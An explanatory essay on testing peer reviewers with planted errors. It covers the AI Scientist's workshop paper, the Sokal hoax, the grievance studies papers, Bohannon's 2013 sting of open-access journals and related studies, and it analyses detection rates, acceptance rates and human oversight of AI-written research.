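# Testing reviewers with planted errors, from the Sokal hoax and Bohannon's sting to AI-written research

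## What it means to test reviewers with planted errors

AI systems now write whole research papers, and journals and conferences expect people to check them. Nobody knows what share of the errors this checking catches. One way to find out is a planted-error test, in which someone deliberately puts a mistake into a text, records it, gives the text to reviewers who do not know where it is, and counts how many point it out. Researchers ran such tests on human peer reviewers well before language models could write a paper. The method is also related to two famous cases. In 1996, the physicist Alan Sokal placed a nonsense article in a cultural studies journal, and in 2013, John Bohannon sent a fatally flawed paper to 304 open-access journals.

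Peer review, in which independent experts assess a manuscript before publication, is under strain from the volume of submissions. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about double the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people, as Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* Graduate students and junior researchers do much of the reviewing, unpaid.

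AI also changes what happens before a paper reaches a reviewer. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a topic and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and proofs that the two researchers expect would take months to review. They had found no major scientific error so far, but had most of the work still to check. They point out that publishing assumes authors have checked their work before reviewers see it. When one person can produce more than they can read, that first check doesn't happen. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) still holds humans ultimately responsible for the accuracy of anything written with AI's help, in Section V of its recommendations, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*.

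### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

The AI Scientist is a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several university researchers. Given a broad topic, it proposes ideas, searches the literature, writes and runs code for experiments, plots the results and writes the manuscript. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes the system. According to Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, team member Jeff Clune said each paper costs around $140 and takes up to 15 hours of running time.

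In 2025, with the organisers' agreement, the team submitted three of the system's manuscripts to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-written, but not which ones. People chose the most promising ideas and the best of several finished drafts, but did not edit the manuscripts. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average threshold for acceptance at the workshop, which accepted 70% of submissions. The other two fell below the threshold.

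"Passed peer review" needs a small qualification, because the organisers never held the final meta-review, at which they could still have rejected the paper. They skipped it because the team had promised to withdraw any successful paper. Sakana AI acknowledges this in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025). According to Lu and colleagues, the organisers said that they would very probably have accepted the paper.

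The paper asks whether a certain penalty during training helps a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts, tests this on simple arithmetic expressions, and reports that the penalty does not help. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, then went through the text and the code themselves and found a number of mistakes:

- The paper describes its test expressions as unseen during training. When the team regenerated the data ten times, about 57% of the test items on average also appeared in the training set, which could badly undermine the results.
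- The text concludes that adding an attention mechanism (a component that lets the network focus on relevant parts of its input) made little difference. The accompanying figure shows the version with attention reaching 100% accuracy and clearly beating the plain one.
- One caption describes falling accuracy where the graph plots rising loss, a slip that leaves the meaning roughly intact.
- The wording suggests that the penalty acts on the network's hidden states, its running internal memory. In the code it acts on the input embeddings, the numerical codes for the symbols going in.
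- The paper credits a standard network design, the LSTM, to a 2016 textbook instead of the researchers who introduced it in 1997.

The workshop reviewers asked for a clearer reason why the penalty should work, tests on other network designs, and tasks beyond synthetic arithmetic. The team's summary of the three reviews mentions none of the mistakes above. This is only limited evidence that the reviewers missed them, since a summary can leave things out and the team published only two of the reviews (the third reviewer did not answer a request for permission). Still, one of the published reviews describes the penalty as acting on the hidden state, so that reviewer had accepted the misleading wording. In the other published review, the reviewer chose a confidence rating that means they had quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

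The team found the overlap when it examined the code, and a reviewer reading only the manuscript would have had little chance of spotting it. The mistaken claim about attention was easier to spot, because the sentence and the figure that contradicts it are in the same appendix.

### From editor to reviewers to decision

A manuscript normally goes first to an editor, who may reject it without consulting anyone. Otherwise, two or more reviewers in the field read it, write reports and usually recommend a verdict. The editor weighs the reports and accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. Conferences work in much the same way, with an area chair or the organisers writing a meta-review that draws the reviews together.

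Reviewers only advise. ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* states that a journal need not send a manuscript out for review or follow reviewers' recommendations, and that editors may decide on grounds unrelated to quality, such as whether the paper suits the journal. An editor can also reject a paper after accepting it if doubts arise about its integrity. After publication, readers can send criticisms, and medical journals should give them a way to do so.

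An error can go uncorrected at any of these points. The author may never have looked for it. The editor may reject the paper for its topic before anyone examines the error. A reviewer may miss it, or notice it but think it too trivial to report. If the reviewer does report it, the editor may decide that it does not matter, or the author may promise a correction and not make it. Someone who sees only the final decision cannot tell which of these happened.

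### Detection and acceptance

A *planted error* is a mistake that someone puts into a text deliberately, and records, to see whether a reviewer finds it. A *natural error* is one that the author or the AI model made unaided, like the overlapping data in the workshop paper. Three rates describe what happens to a text under review:

- The *detection rate* is the share of the errors present that reviewers point out.
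- The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound items that reviewers wrongly flag as errors.
- The *acceptance rate* is the share of submissions that a journal or conference accepts.

An invented example shows that a journal can reject a paper without noticing its planted errors, or accept it after its reviewers have found most of them. A tester makes up four of a paper's 20 references, citing works that do not exist, and sends the paper to two journals. At Journal A, the reviewers look up none of the references but find the topic too narrow, and the editor rejects the paper. At Journal B, the reviewers report five references that they believe are fabricated. Three of these are planted, and two are real but obscure. The editor assumes all five are careless mistakes, asks for a corrected list and accepts the paper.

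| | Journal A | Journal B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted references pointed out | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Detection rate | 0% | 75% |
| Genuine references wrongly flagged | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 12.5% |
| Decision | Reject | Accept |

Journal A made the stricter decision, but its reviewers caught none of the planted errors. The false alarm rate matters because a reviewer can get a high detection rate by complaining about everything. A reviewer who declared all 20 references fabricated would score 100% on detection, but also 100% on false alarms.

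Real cases are similar. Yamada and colleagues knew about the overlap, the misread figure and the other errors, but in their own review they still gave the workshop paper 5 out of 10, a borderline accept by workshop standards. Sakana AI mentions another group whose partly AI-written papers were accepted by a track meant to be inclusive, even though the reviewers on average advised rejection. Conversely, Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had AI models review published articles, and the models gave harsh verdicts while missing many of the flaws he had planted.

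The same distinction matters for reading claims that a reviewer, human or machine, is accurate. Lu and colleagues found the AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer to be on a par with human reviewers, based on how well its verdicts matched the conference's actual decisions. On papers from 2025, too recent to have been in the model's training data, its balanced accuracy was 66%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that it would also accept and the share of rejected papers that it would also reject.) The figure for humans was also 66%, taken from an experiment on how well reviewers at another conference agreed with one another. The Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that the conference had rejected, while the human reviewers rejected about half of those that their counterparts had accepted. These numbers all measure agreement with a committee's decisions,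 so they don't show how many errors anyone found.

### Oversight and automation bias

*Human oversight* means people checking an AI system's output with the power to correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it more fully as deliberately monitoring the system's operation and output and intervening when a risk is seen. In peer review, reviewers do most of the monitoring, but the editor has the power to intervene. A test that counts the errors reviewers report therefore measures only monitoring. Even if reviewers do well on it, oversight is poor if editors accept papers despite the errors reported.

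Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to work. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, a person recognises faulty output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, a person corrects the faulty output and relies on the sound output, ideally so that person and machine together do better than either would alone. Planted errors most directly test error detection. For synergy, the false alarm rate matters too, because an overseer who distrusts everything throws away good work. Gaube and colleagues also warn that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. A reviewer who is answerable for results that only the code could confirm, but who has no access to the code, is in roughly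 that position.

Overseers are known to be prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them in use, and so that those people can remain aware of automation bias. The article covers high-risk systems rather than AI-written papers as such, but reviewers of those papers plausibly have the same weakness. Language models write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right, so readers lose some of the cues, such as clumsy wording or visible hesitation, that might put them on guard.

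The workshop paper cannot show whether automation bias played any part, because its reviewers did not know which submissions a machine had written. The warning may also have made them read every submission more warily than usual. Reviewers might well have missed the same mistakes in a graduate student's paper.

### Why the record helps

A detection rate is the number of errors reviewers pointed out divided by the number of errors in the paper. The first number can be counted from the reports, but for natural errors the second is almost never available. Suppose reviewers correctly identify six mistakes. Their reports would read the same whether the paper contained eight mistakes or sixty, though with sixty they would have missed nine in ten. Even for the workshop paper, which its makers examined far more closely than most papers are examined, we have only a list of the errors that one team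 happened to find.

A tester who plants errors in a text, and records them before anyone reviews it, knows how many planted errors there are to find. The tester can also send the same error to many reviewers, which helps show whether a reviewer missed it because it was hard to spot or because they read carelessly. Other reviewers can be given a *clean copy*, a version with nothing planted, to see how often they object to sound material. The text around the planted errors will usually contain natural errors too, so an objection that matches nothing on the tester's list may still be correct, and somebody has to check it. The larger assumption is that reviewers catch planted and natural errors at similar rates, which depends on how closely the two resemble each other.

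Evidence on how well reviewers perform comes from several sources. In hoaxes and stings, people covertly submit deliberately flawed papers to see what journals accept. In controlled trials, researchers insert known errors into manuscripts and count how many the reviewers report. Audits of published work find unplanted errors that got through review, including fabricated references. In more recent experiments, researchers give people faulty AI-written text or give AI reviewers flawed papers. Sokal's article, the oldest and most famous hoax considered here, was a single submission to one journal.

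## The Sokal hoax and what a single accepted paper can show

In late 1994 Alan Sokal, a theoretical physicist at New York University, sent an article titled "Transgressing the Boundaries: Toward a Transformative Hermeneutics of Quantum Gravity" to *Social Text*, a left-wing journal of cultural studies. In it he claimed that quantum gravity, the still speculative physics of space and time at extremely small scales, supported postmodern philosophy and progressive politics. He believed none of this. The journal printed the article in spring 1996, in a special issue on the "Science Wars", a quarrel between scientists and scholars who studied science as a social activity. Three weeks later Sokal announced the hoax in the magazine *Lingua Franca*.

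In *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, Sokal called his hoax an "admittedly uncontrolled" experiment. He wanted to know whether a leading cultural studies journal would publish an article "liberally salted with nonsense" if it sounded good and flattered the editors' ideological preconceptions.

### What Sokal planted

Most of the article is not gibberish. The physicist Steven Weinberg (1996), in *Sokal's Hoax*, found its views surreal but mostly clear, and much of its physics accurate. In an afterword to the hoax, Sokal (1996), in *Transgressing the Boundaries*, regretted that he had managed only a handful of truly meaningless sentences. He mostly planted false statements about science and conclusions that do not follow from anything before them. Three of the false statements are:

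- **The gravitational field is "a noncommuting (and hence nonlinear) operator".** Operations fail to commute when doing them in a different order changes the result. An operation is linear if applying it to a sum gives the same answer as applying it to each part and then adding. Neither property settles the other. Rotations in space are linear, but if you turn a book about one axis and then another, it ends up in a different position than if you make the same turns in reverse order. Weinberg points out that quantum mechanics deals with things that are both noncommuting and linear.
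- **Physicists now see pi and Newton's constant G in their "ineluctable historicity".** Pi has a mathematical definition, so no discovery in physics can alter it. Both numbers still appear as constants in the equations of general relativity.
- **The axiom of equality in set theory reflects "nineteenth-century liberal origins".** The axiom states only that two sets are identical if and only if they have the same elements. The same passage connects the axiom of choice with the "pro-choice" position on abortion. As the philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel explained in a letter in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), that axiom is about forming a set by taking exactly one member from each of a group of non-overlapping sets.

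Sokal thought any undergraduate physics or mathematics major would recognise the spoof. Some passages should have puzzled even readers with no scientific training, such as the claim that quantum field theory had confirmed the psychoanalytic speculations of Jacques Lacan. But all the works he cited were real and all the quotations accurate, so an editor who looked up every reference would have found nothing wrong.

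### How the article got into print

*Social Text* had no peer review. A collective of editors read submissions and decided among themselves what to publish. Andrew Ross, the co-editor who put the special issue together, gave the editors' account in a statement that Rolfe Windward (1996) forwarded to an academic mailing list under the heading *Re: Sokal article*. The editors had found the article "a little hokey" and would have rejected it as sophomoric or outdated if a humanist or social scientist had written it. Because Sokal was a physicist, they took it for an earnest, awkward attempt to find support in philosophy for developments in his own field. They asked him to cut much of the philosophical speculation and most of the footnotes. He refused, and they left the article undecided for some months until they found a place for it in the special issue.

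Thirty years after the affair, Bruce Robbins, the other co-editor, recalls in *Belittled Magazine* that the article got only four readings, all positive. None of the editors consulted a physicist. In *On Being Hoaxed* (1996), Robbins admitted that they should have, and that they should not have let the piece through as "politically convenient".

*Sokal's Reply to Social Text Editorial* objected that the editors' chronology conflicted with letters and emails Sokal had kept. Ross's own accounts also differ on when the article was accepted. In Times Higher Education, he put the acceptance before the plan for a special issue, but in his earlier statement the article had not yet been accepted at that point. In both accounts, no outside reviewer saw the article.

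### Zero detections in one trial

The editors did not send the article to reviewers, so the hoax cannot show how often reviewers detect errors. Sokal tested an editorial decision, and the editors said that his profession and the theme of the issue strongly influenced it. They noticed that the article was clumsy, but attributed this to a physicist writing outside his field. Steve Fuller, a sociologist with an article in the same issue, reacted similarly. In his letter to Lingua Franca, he recalled thinking that Sokal must know little about the history of physics.

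Suppose we generously count the editors as one reviewer who missed the errors. The observed detection rate is then 0 out of 1, or 0%, and the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0% to 97.5%. The upper limit is the detection rate *p* at which one reviewer would still miss the errors 2.5% of the time, so 1 − *p* = 0.025 and *p* = 97.5%. One miss is therefore compatible with reviewers who never catch such errors and with reviewers who almost always do.

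If *n* independent reviewers all miss, the upper limit becomes 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*):

| Reviewers, all of whom miss | 95% exact interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 97.5% |
| 4 | 0 to 60.2% |
| 10 | 0 to 30.8% |
| 100 | 0 to 3.6% |

The second row does not apply to the four readings that Robbins mentions. The readers belonged to one collective with shared interests, so their judgements were not independent, and a reader who voted in favour may still have seen errors. Sokal's blunders should not be counted as separate trials either, because a single cause, the lack of a physicist, explains all of the missed physics errors.

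By the same arithmetic, one acceptance from one submission gives an interval of 2.5% to 100% for the acceptance rate. Estimating how often journals accept flawed papers therefore requires submitting to many of them, as Bohannon did.

A single case can still refute a claim that something never happens, such as the claim that a cultural studies journal with well-known editors would never print elementary errors about physics. A single case can also show how a failure came about, if the people involved explain themselves. Here the editors' explanation is more informative than the acceptance. It counts against one half of Sokal's hypothesis, since they did not think the article sounded good, but gives some support to the other half, since they wanted a scientist who seemed to be on their side. However, the editors were recalling their decision after the event, when they were embarrassed. To test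 the hypothesis properly, Sokal would have needed at least one more article, just as nonsensical but with conclusions the editors disliked.

### The editors' defence and Sokal's concession

Ross mainly defended *Social Text* as a journal of opinion that did not use referees and whose editors never claimed it worked like a scientific journal. That is a good reason not to treat the hoax as evidence about peer review. In *Re: Andrew Ross*, Jay Lemke (1996), a professor at the City University of New York, found the editors' story believable and thought Sokal had not run a fair test. He suggested that Sokal should have tried *Postmodern Culture*, which had regular peer review.

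Ross also argued that the editors had printed the article as a "symptomatic document" of how a physicist might approach philosophy, so it mattered little that it was a parody. This argument is much weaker, because a document of what a physicist thinks loses most of its value if the physicist does not think it. Lemke would also have expected an editorial note hinting at why the journal had included such an odd piece, while Ross relied on readers to work that out from the context. Ross soon conceded in Times Higher Education that publishing it had been a mistake.

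The remaining defence was about trust. Ross wrote that open-minded publishing depends on authors' good faith, and the literary scholar Stanley Fish made a similar argument in The New York Times. Boghossian and Nagel replied that referees have to trust an experimenter's reported results because they usually can't verify them, but that Sokal had reported no experiment, only arguments that anyone could judge from the page. I think they are right about the article's logic. Its physics was harder for literary scholars to judge, but they could have asked a physicist.

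Sokal narrowed his claims over the following year. In 1996 he wrote that the result showed, at the very least, that some fashionable parts of the American academic left had become intellectually lazy. In *What the Social Text Affair Does and Does Not Prove*, Sokal (1997) held that not much follows from the mere fact of publication. It proved only that the editors of "one rather marginal journal" had neglected their duty, not that cultural studies is nonsense or that its standards are generally lax. He had called the same journal a leading one when he announced the hoax. He added in a note that the parody would almost certainly have failed at a mainstream sociology-of-science journal.

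The narrower claim fits the evidence much better, but it is still partly overstated. Sokal wrote that the editors published the article *solely* because it came from a convenient ally, flattered their preconceptions and attacked their enemies. A single acceptance does not show that these were the only reasons, and the editors gave others, such as curiosity about a physicist who read French philosophy.

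Sokal based his larger criticism on the article's contents. He pointed out that its silliest passages were genuine quotations from prominent French and American intellectuals. Readers can check those quotations whether or not any journal accepted the parody, and Weinberg also thought that the scientific mistakes in them pointed to a problem beyond *Social Text*. But Sokal had picked the silliest quotations he could find, so they are weak evidence of how common such writing was. Stephen Hilgartner, a professor of science and technology studies, also objected that Sokal had lumped together people with different outlooks, research questions and disciplines (*Commentators reexamine physicist Alan Sokal's purposeful 1996 parody paper*, Physics Today, 2017).

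### The grievance studies papers

In 2017 and 2018 Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian tried a similar hoax on a larger scale, this time on peer-reviewed journals. Lindsay is a mathematician, Pluckrose had studied medieval religious writing, and Boghossian taught philosophy at Portland State University. They targeted fields such as gender, race and fat studies, which they called "grievance studies" because they believed these fields put social grievances ahead of truth. One paper, under the invented name Helen Wilson, presented a supposed study of rape culture among dogs in Portland's parks. Another was part of a chapter of Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, reworked as a feminist essay.

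The three wrote 20 papers in ten months and had seven accepted, according to CounterPunch's *Sokal 2.0* (2019). Journals had published four of the seven by October 2018, when Wall Street Journal reporters discovered that Helen Wilson did not exist and the project ended early. Six other papers had failed, and another seven were still under review.

The acceptance rate depends on the denominator. Seven acceptances are 35% of all the papers, but 54% of the 13 with a final outcome. Mikko Lagerspetz, whose later analysis of the reviews and decisions appeared in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, counted 21 final decisions by journals, a third of them acceptances. His total is higher because the authors could send a rejected paper to another journal. All three figures are acceptance rates, not detection rates.

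The reviewers' reports also make the hoax harder to interpret. Some reviewers of the accepted papers were respectful and gave detailed advice. Lagerspetz found that the hoaxers followed this advice closely and learned fairly quickly how to write an acceptable article, until their hoaxes began to be hard to distinguish from serious papers. By then it was no longer clear what a reviewer was supposed to catch. Kind remarks are also poor evidence that a reviewer was fooled. David Schieber, who had reviewed one of the rejected papers, complained that the hoaxers quoted him selectively and used his attempt to help the paper's authors to condemn his field.

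Several of the papers reported invented data. Boghossian and Nagel had distinguished this situation from Sokal's, because a reviewer who sees only a manuscript usually cannot tell whether the author made the observations. The journalist Daniel Engber argued in Slate that peer review offers almost no protection against fabricated data in any field, so the same sting would have worked on almost any empirical discipline. Consistent with this, Lagerspetz found that papers claiming to rest on empirical data had a better chance of acceptance. But the objection doesn't apply to all seven accepted papers. The *Mein Kampf* essay and a paper on the ethics of satire that the philosophy journal *Hypatia* accepted rested on arguments that reviewers could read for themselves.

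The project also had no control group. The hoaxers didn't send comparable papers to journals in other fields, such as economics or psychology, so nobody can tell whether grievance studies journals were unusually easy to fool. Journals with higher impact factors (a measure of how often other researchers cite them) rejected more of the papers, and the political scientist Yascha Mounk noted that sociology journals rejected every one they received. These patterns hint that a journal's standing may have mattered as much as its politics, but the hoaxers had not chosen journals in a way that could separate the two.

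Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian replied that they had been doing a kind of ethnography, learning the habits of an academic culture by taking part in it, rather than running a controlled experiment. Mounk similarly argued that they had set out to show that it was *possible* to publish such papers in these journals, and had shown it. I agree with him, but their claim that whole fields were corrupt needs the comparison they did not make.

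Portland State investigated Boghossian, the only one of the three it employed, for doing research on human subjects, the editors and reviewers, without approval. In 2019 the university found that he had broken its rules. Supporters had written to the university on his behalf, among them the biologist Richard Dawkins, who compared the invented material to a novelist's fiction. Editors disagreed, and one at *Hypatia* pointed to the time and effort referees put into their reports. Sokal also supported Boghossian, although in his own hoax he had signed his real name and invented no data.

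## Bohannon's 2013 sting of 304 open-access journals

Sokal submitted his hoax to one journal. John Bohannon, a science journalist with a doctorate in molecular biology, sent versions of the same bad paper to 304 journals between January and August 2013. *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, his account in Science that October, reported that more than half of the journals had accepted the paper.

Bohannon targeted open-access journals, which anyone can read for free, that charge authors a fee for publication. Such a journal earns money only from the papers it accepts. The idea came from a complaint by Aline Noutcha, a biologist at the University of Port Harcourt in Nigeria. She had believed that publication in one of these journals was free, but the journal asked for $150 after accepting her study of a mosquito. A friend in the United States eventually paid a reduced fee of $90. Bohannon wanted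 to know how many publishers like this one carried out the peer review they advertised.

### One paper in hundreds of versions

Every version of the paper followed the same template, in which molecule X from lichen species Y inhibits the growth of cancer cell Z. A computer program filled in X, Y and Z and added invented authors at invented African institutions, such as Ocorrafoo Cobange of the Wassee Institute of Medicine. The data and conclusions never changed, so Bohannon could compare the journals' decisions.

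The paper describes two experiments on cancer cells in a test tube. In one, the cells receive increasing doses of the molecule. In the other, they also receive increasing doses of radiation. Bohannon planted three main flaws:

- **No dose effect.** According to the caption of the first graph, higher doses of the molecule slow growth more. In the graph itself, the effect is modest and identical at every dose, although the doses span five orders of magnitude.
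- **No ethanol in the controls.** The treated cells received the molecule in a solution containing a lot of ethanol, which is toxic to cells. The control cells did not get the same solution, so the alcohol alone explains the difference.
- **No radiation in the controls.** Radiation slows cell growth by itself. Because the control cells received none, the experiment cannot show that the molecule makes cells more sensitive to it.

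A reviewer could find all three in the manuscript itself, without seeing any code or raw data.

Two groups of molecular biologists at Harvard read drafts as stand-in reviewers. They thought fluent English might look suspicious coming from the paper's fictitious authors, so Bohannon used Google Translate to put the text into French and back, and corrected the worst mistakes. They also helped him tone down data so strange that they looked like a possible breakthrough, because he wanted common blunders that were "boringly bad". Their review makes it credible that a competent reviewer could find the flaws, but it can't show how often reviewers would find them, because the biologists knew the paper was fake and were helping to write it.

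### Choosing journals and answering their replies

Bohannon chose the journals from two lists. The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) was the leading register of credible titles. Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado in Denver, kept a blacklist of publishers he considered "predatory" because of practices such as undisclosed charges. Critics complained that some of Beall's criteria, including poor English, were unfair to publishers outside the United States.

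In October 2012 the DOAJ listed 8,250 journals. Bohannon kept those that published in English and charged standard fees, which left 2,054 journals from 438 publishers. Beall's list named 181 publishers, 35 of which were also among the 438. Bohannon then dropped publishers without a general science, biology, chemistry or medical journal, and a few that required payment on submission. He ended up with 304 publishers: 167 only in the DOAJ, 121 only on Beall's list and 16 on both. From each publisher he picked the journal whose subject best matched the paper.

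If a journal rejected the paper, Bohannon stopped there. If it asked for changes to layout or format, he made them. If a reviewer raised a serious scientific problem, he sent back a "revised" version that added photos of lichens, fancier formatting and more detail about methods but left the fatal flaws in place. If a journal accepted the paper, he withdrew it, writing that he had discovered an embarrassing mistake that invalidated the conclusions.

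### From 304 submissions to 36 scientific comments

When *Science* went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Another 29 seemed to be derelict, and 20 still had the paper under review. Of the 255 journals that reached a decision, 62% accepted the paper. Applying that rate to all the active journals assumes that the 20 undecided ones would have decided much like the others. If all 20 had accepted, the rate would have been 64%, and if all had rejected, 57%. Dividing by all 304 submissions gives 52%, but that counts the apparently derelict journals as if they had rejected the paper.

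About 60% of the 255 decisions came with no sign of peer review. Of the 106 journals that visibly reviewed the paper, 70% accepted it. Most of their reviews dealt only with layout, formatting and language. Only 36 submissions drew comments recognising any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of them anyway.

Bohannon also published his data journal by journal, and Big Think's *Science’s Peer Review Sting* reproduces them in tables. Each review is marked as substantial, superficial or absent, and the 36 substantial ones match the 36 submissions with scientific comments. Counting the entries gives this breakdown:

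| Decision | Substantial review | Superficial review | No visible review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 16 | 59 | 82 | 157 |
| Rejected | 20 | 8 | 70 | 98 |
| Total | 36 | 67 | 152 | 255 |

The table contains 103 reviewed papers instead of 106, a small discrepancy that Bohannon does not explain.

About 34% of the visible reviews named a scientific flaw (36 out of 106, or 35% with the table's 103). This rate counts each journal once, however many reviewers it used, and gives full credit for noticing any one flaw. Reviewers probably pointed out a smaller share of all the planted flaws.

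About two thirds of the rejections came without visible review. If 70% of the 106 journals that reviewed the paper accepted it, about 74 accepted it and 32 rejected it. That leaves 66 of the 98 rejections, or 67%, without visible review. The table gives 70 of 98, or 71%. Both figures assume that journals that sent no comments had obtained none, although an editor might have consulted someone and not passed the remarks on.

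At 16 journals somebody noticed a scientific problem and the editor still accepted the paper, so the 62% acceptance rate is not the rate at which journals missed the errors. These editors may have ignored their reviewers or trusted that Bohannon's revision had fixed what the reviewers complained about. The *Journal of International Medical Research*, published by Sage, is among the 16 in the table, yet Bohannon reports that it accepted the paper and sent a bill for $3,100 without asking for any change to the science.

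Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Only 20 of the 98 came with a recorded comment on the science. The journals that rejected the paper without visible review include *Neurosurgical Focus*, *Radiology Case Reports* and *Algae*, whose editors could have turned down a paper on lichens and cancer after reading the title. Others may have seen the flaws at once and sent a standard letter. If none of the other 78 rejections involved a noticed flaw, 36 of the 255 journals (14%) noticed one. If all 78 did, the figure is 114 (45%). Both figures assume that no journal noticed a flaw but accepted the paper without mentioning it.

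Journals that visibly reviewed the paper also accepted it more often than those that did not, 73% against 54% in the table. The difference arose because many of the stricter editors rejected the paper before sending it to reviewers, so the journals that reviewed it included fewer strict ones.

### How the choice of journals sets the headline

Acceptance depended heavily on which list a publisher came from. In Science, Bohannon gives rates of 82% for publishers on Beall's list and 45% for those in the DOAJ, counting only journals that reached a decision. Separating out the 16 publishers on both lists gives slightly different figures:

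| Source | Submissions | Accepted | Rejected | Acceptance rate among decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAJ only | 167 | 64 | 80 | 44% |
| Both lists | 16 | 9 | 5 | 64% |
| Beall's list only | 121 | 84 | 13 | 87% |
| All | 304 | 157 | 98 | 62% |

The 62% is therefore an average of two very different groups, weighted by how many publishers each list contributed. If nine in ten of the decisions had come from DOAJ-only publishers and the rest from publishers only on Beall's list, the same acceptance rates within each group would have given an overall rate of 49%. The rates also depend on the denominator. Cobey, Rice and colleagues (2020), in *Stress testing journals*, divide by all submissions rather than by decisions and get 69% for Beall's list and 38% for the DOAJ.

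Bohannon also counted every publisher once. Hindawi, which then handled more than 25,000 articles a year in 559 journals, rejected the paper and counted for as much as a publisher with a single obscure title. Michael Eisen, a Berkeley biologist who co-founded the Public Library of Science (PLOS), argued that the journals that accepted the paper did not matter much. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Post Open Access Sting* (2013), Bohannon called this the most legitimate criticism he had heard and conceded that weighting journals by output might lower the acceptance rate. But he pointed out that nobody had done that analysis, and that Elsevier, Wolters Kluwer and Sage had all published journals that accepted the paper.

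Nearly half of the DOAJ publishers that decided on the paper accepted it. This result is harder to dismiss than the overall acceptance rate because the DOAJ was supposed to help authors find credible journals, whereas anyone who trusted Beall's list would have expected the publishers on it to do badly. The DOAJ removed 114 journals after the sting and later made all its journals reapply.

### No subscription journals

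Bohannon's critics objected most often that he had tested no subscription journals. Brembs made the point on his blog the day after publication. According to CJR's *Openly accessible* (2013), Eisen complained that the sting did not show how traditional publishers would have done. A comment on the article, *The Science Peer Review Sting*, described subscription journals matched for field, age and impact factor as a suitable control. The commenter still expected the open-access journals to accept more often.

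Bohannon replied that someone who wants to know how many zebras have a disease does not need to test horses. He said his question was how many fee-charging open-access publishers kept their promise of rigorous review, and his reply is a good one for that question. He tested every eligible publisher instead of drawing a sample, so random sampling error isn't a concern, though the result still depends on one paper sent to one journal per publisher.

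But his article went beyond that question. He wrote of a "Wild West" in academic publishing and a global snapshot of open-access peer review, and a press release promised to expose the dark side of open access. Readers could easily conclude that open access caused the poor peer review, but showing that would require a comparison with subscription journals. Bohannon told CJR that he regretted not making his focus on fee-charging journals clearer. David Roos, the University of Pennsylvania biologist who had passed on Noutcha's complaint, suspected that subscription journals would have done no better.

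Cobey and colleagues later ran a covert test that also included subscription journals. In May 2018 they submitted an article that they had already published in *Nature* to 602 biomedical journals: 201 presumed predatory, 199 open-access and 202 subscription. Within about a month 308 had replied. Four journals, all presumed predatory, accepted the article, 13 asked for revisions and 291 rejected it.

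The open-access and subscription journals behaved similarly. Of those that replied, 40% of open-access journals and 45% of subscription journals rejected the article without outside review because of ethical concerns such as plagiarism or duplicate publication. This partly supports Roos, but recognising a reprinted article is a different task from noticing that control cells received no ethanol, and the DOAJ had tightened its standards by then.

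The study also shows that journals detect an offence more often when it is more visible. Cobey and colleagues sent all the journals the same article, but randomly assigned about half to receive it as a plain Word manuscript and the rest to receive it in *Nature*'s own page layout. Among journals that replied, 54% of those sent the *Nature* layout rejected it on ethical grounds, compared with 32% of those sent the Word version. Rejection was again a poor guide to detection, since 133 of the 291 rejecting journals cited ethical concerns, while 118 said the article was outside their scope.

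### No sound paper for comparison

Bohannon could also have submitted a sound version of his paper. His template-based program could easily have produced copies with proper controls and an accurate caption, and he could have randomly assigned each journal a flawed or sound version. If the journals had also accepted 62% of the sound papers, the flaws would have made no difference to the acceptance rate. If they had accepted 95%, the flaws would have lowered it by 33 percentage points.

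The lack of a comparison with good papers matters less for the acceptances than for the rejections. A journal that promises rigorous review and then accepts a meaningless experiment has failed, however it treats good papers. But a rejection doesn't necessarily show that a journal's review works, because the journal might reject nearly everything from unknown authors.

An older covert test shows that this possibility is real. In 1982 the psychologists Peters and Ceci, in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, described taking 12 articles from 12 respected American psychology journals and submitting each one again to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. They replaced the authors, who came from prestigious departments, with invented ones at invented institutions. The journals normally rejected 80% of submissions, and their referees could see the authors' names,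 according to the abstract as quoted by Sides (2013), in *Is Peer Review Broken?*

The rest of the abstract, quoted in Organizations and Markets' *Blind Review Blindly Reviewing itself* (2013), gives the results. Of 38 editors and reviewers, three (8%) recognised a resubmission, which stopped three of the 12 manuscripts (25%). The journals reviewed the other nine and rejected eight. Sixteen of the 18 referees advised against publication, in many cases because of "serious methodological flaws".

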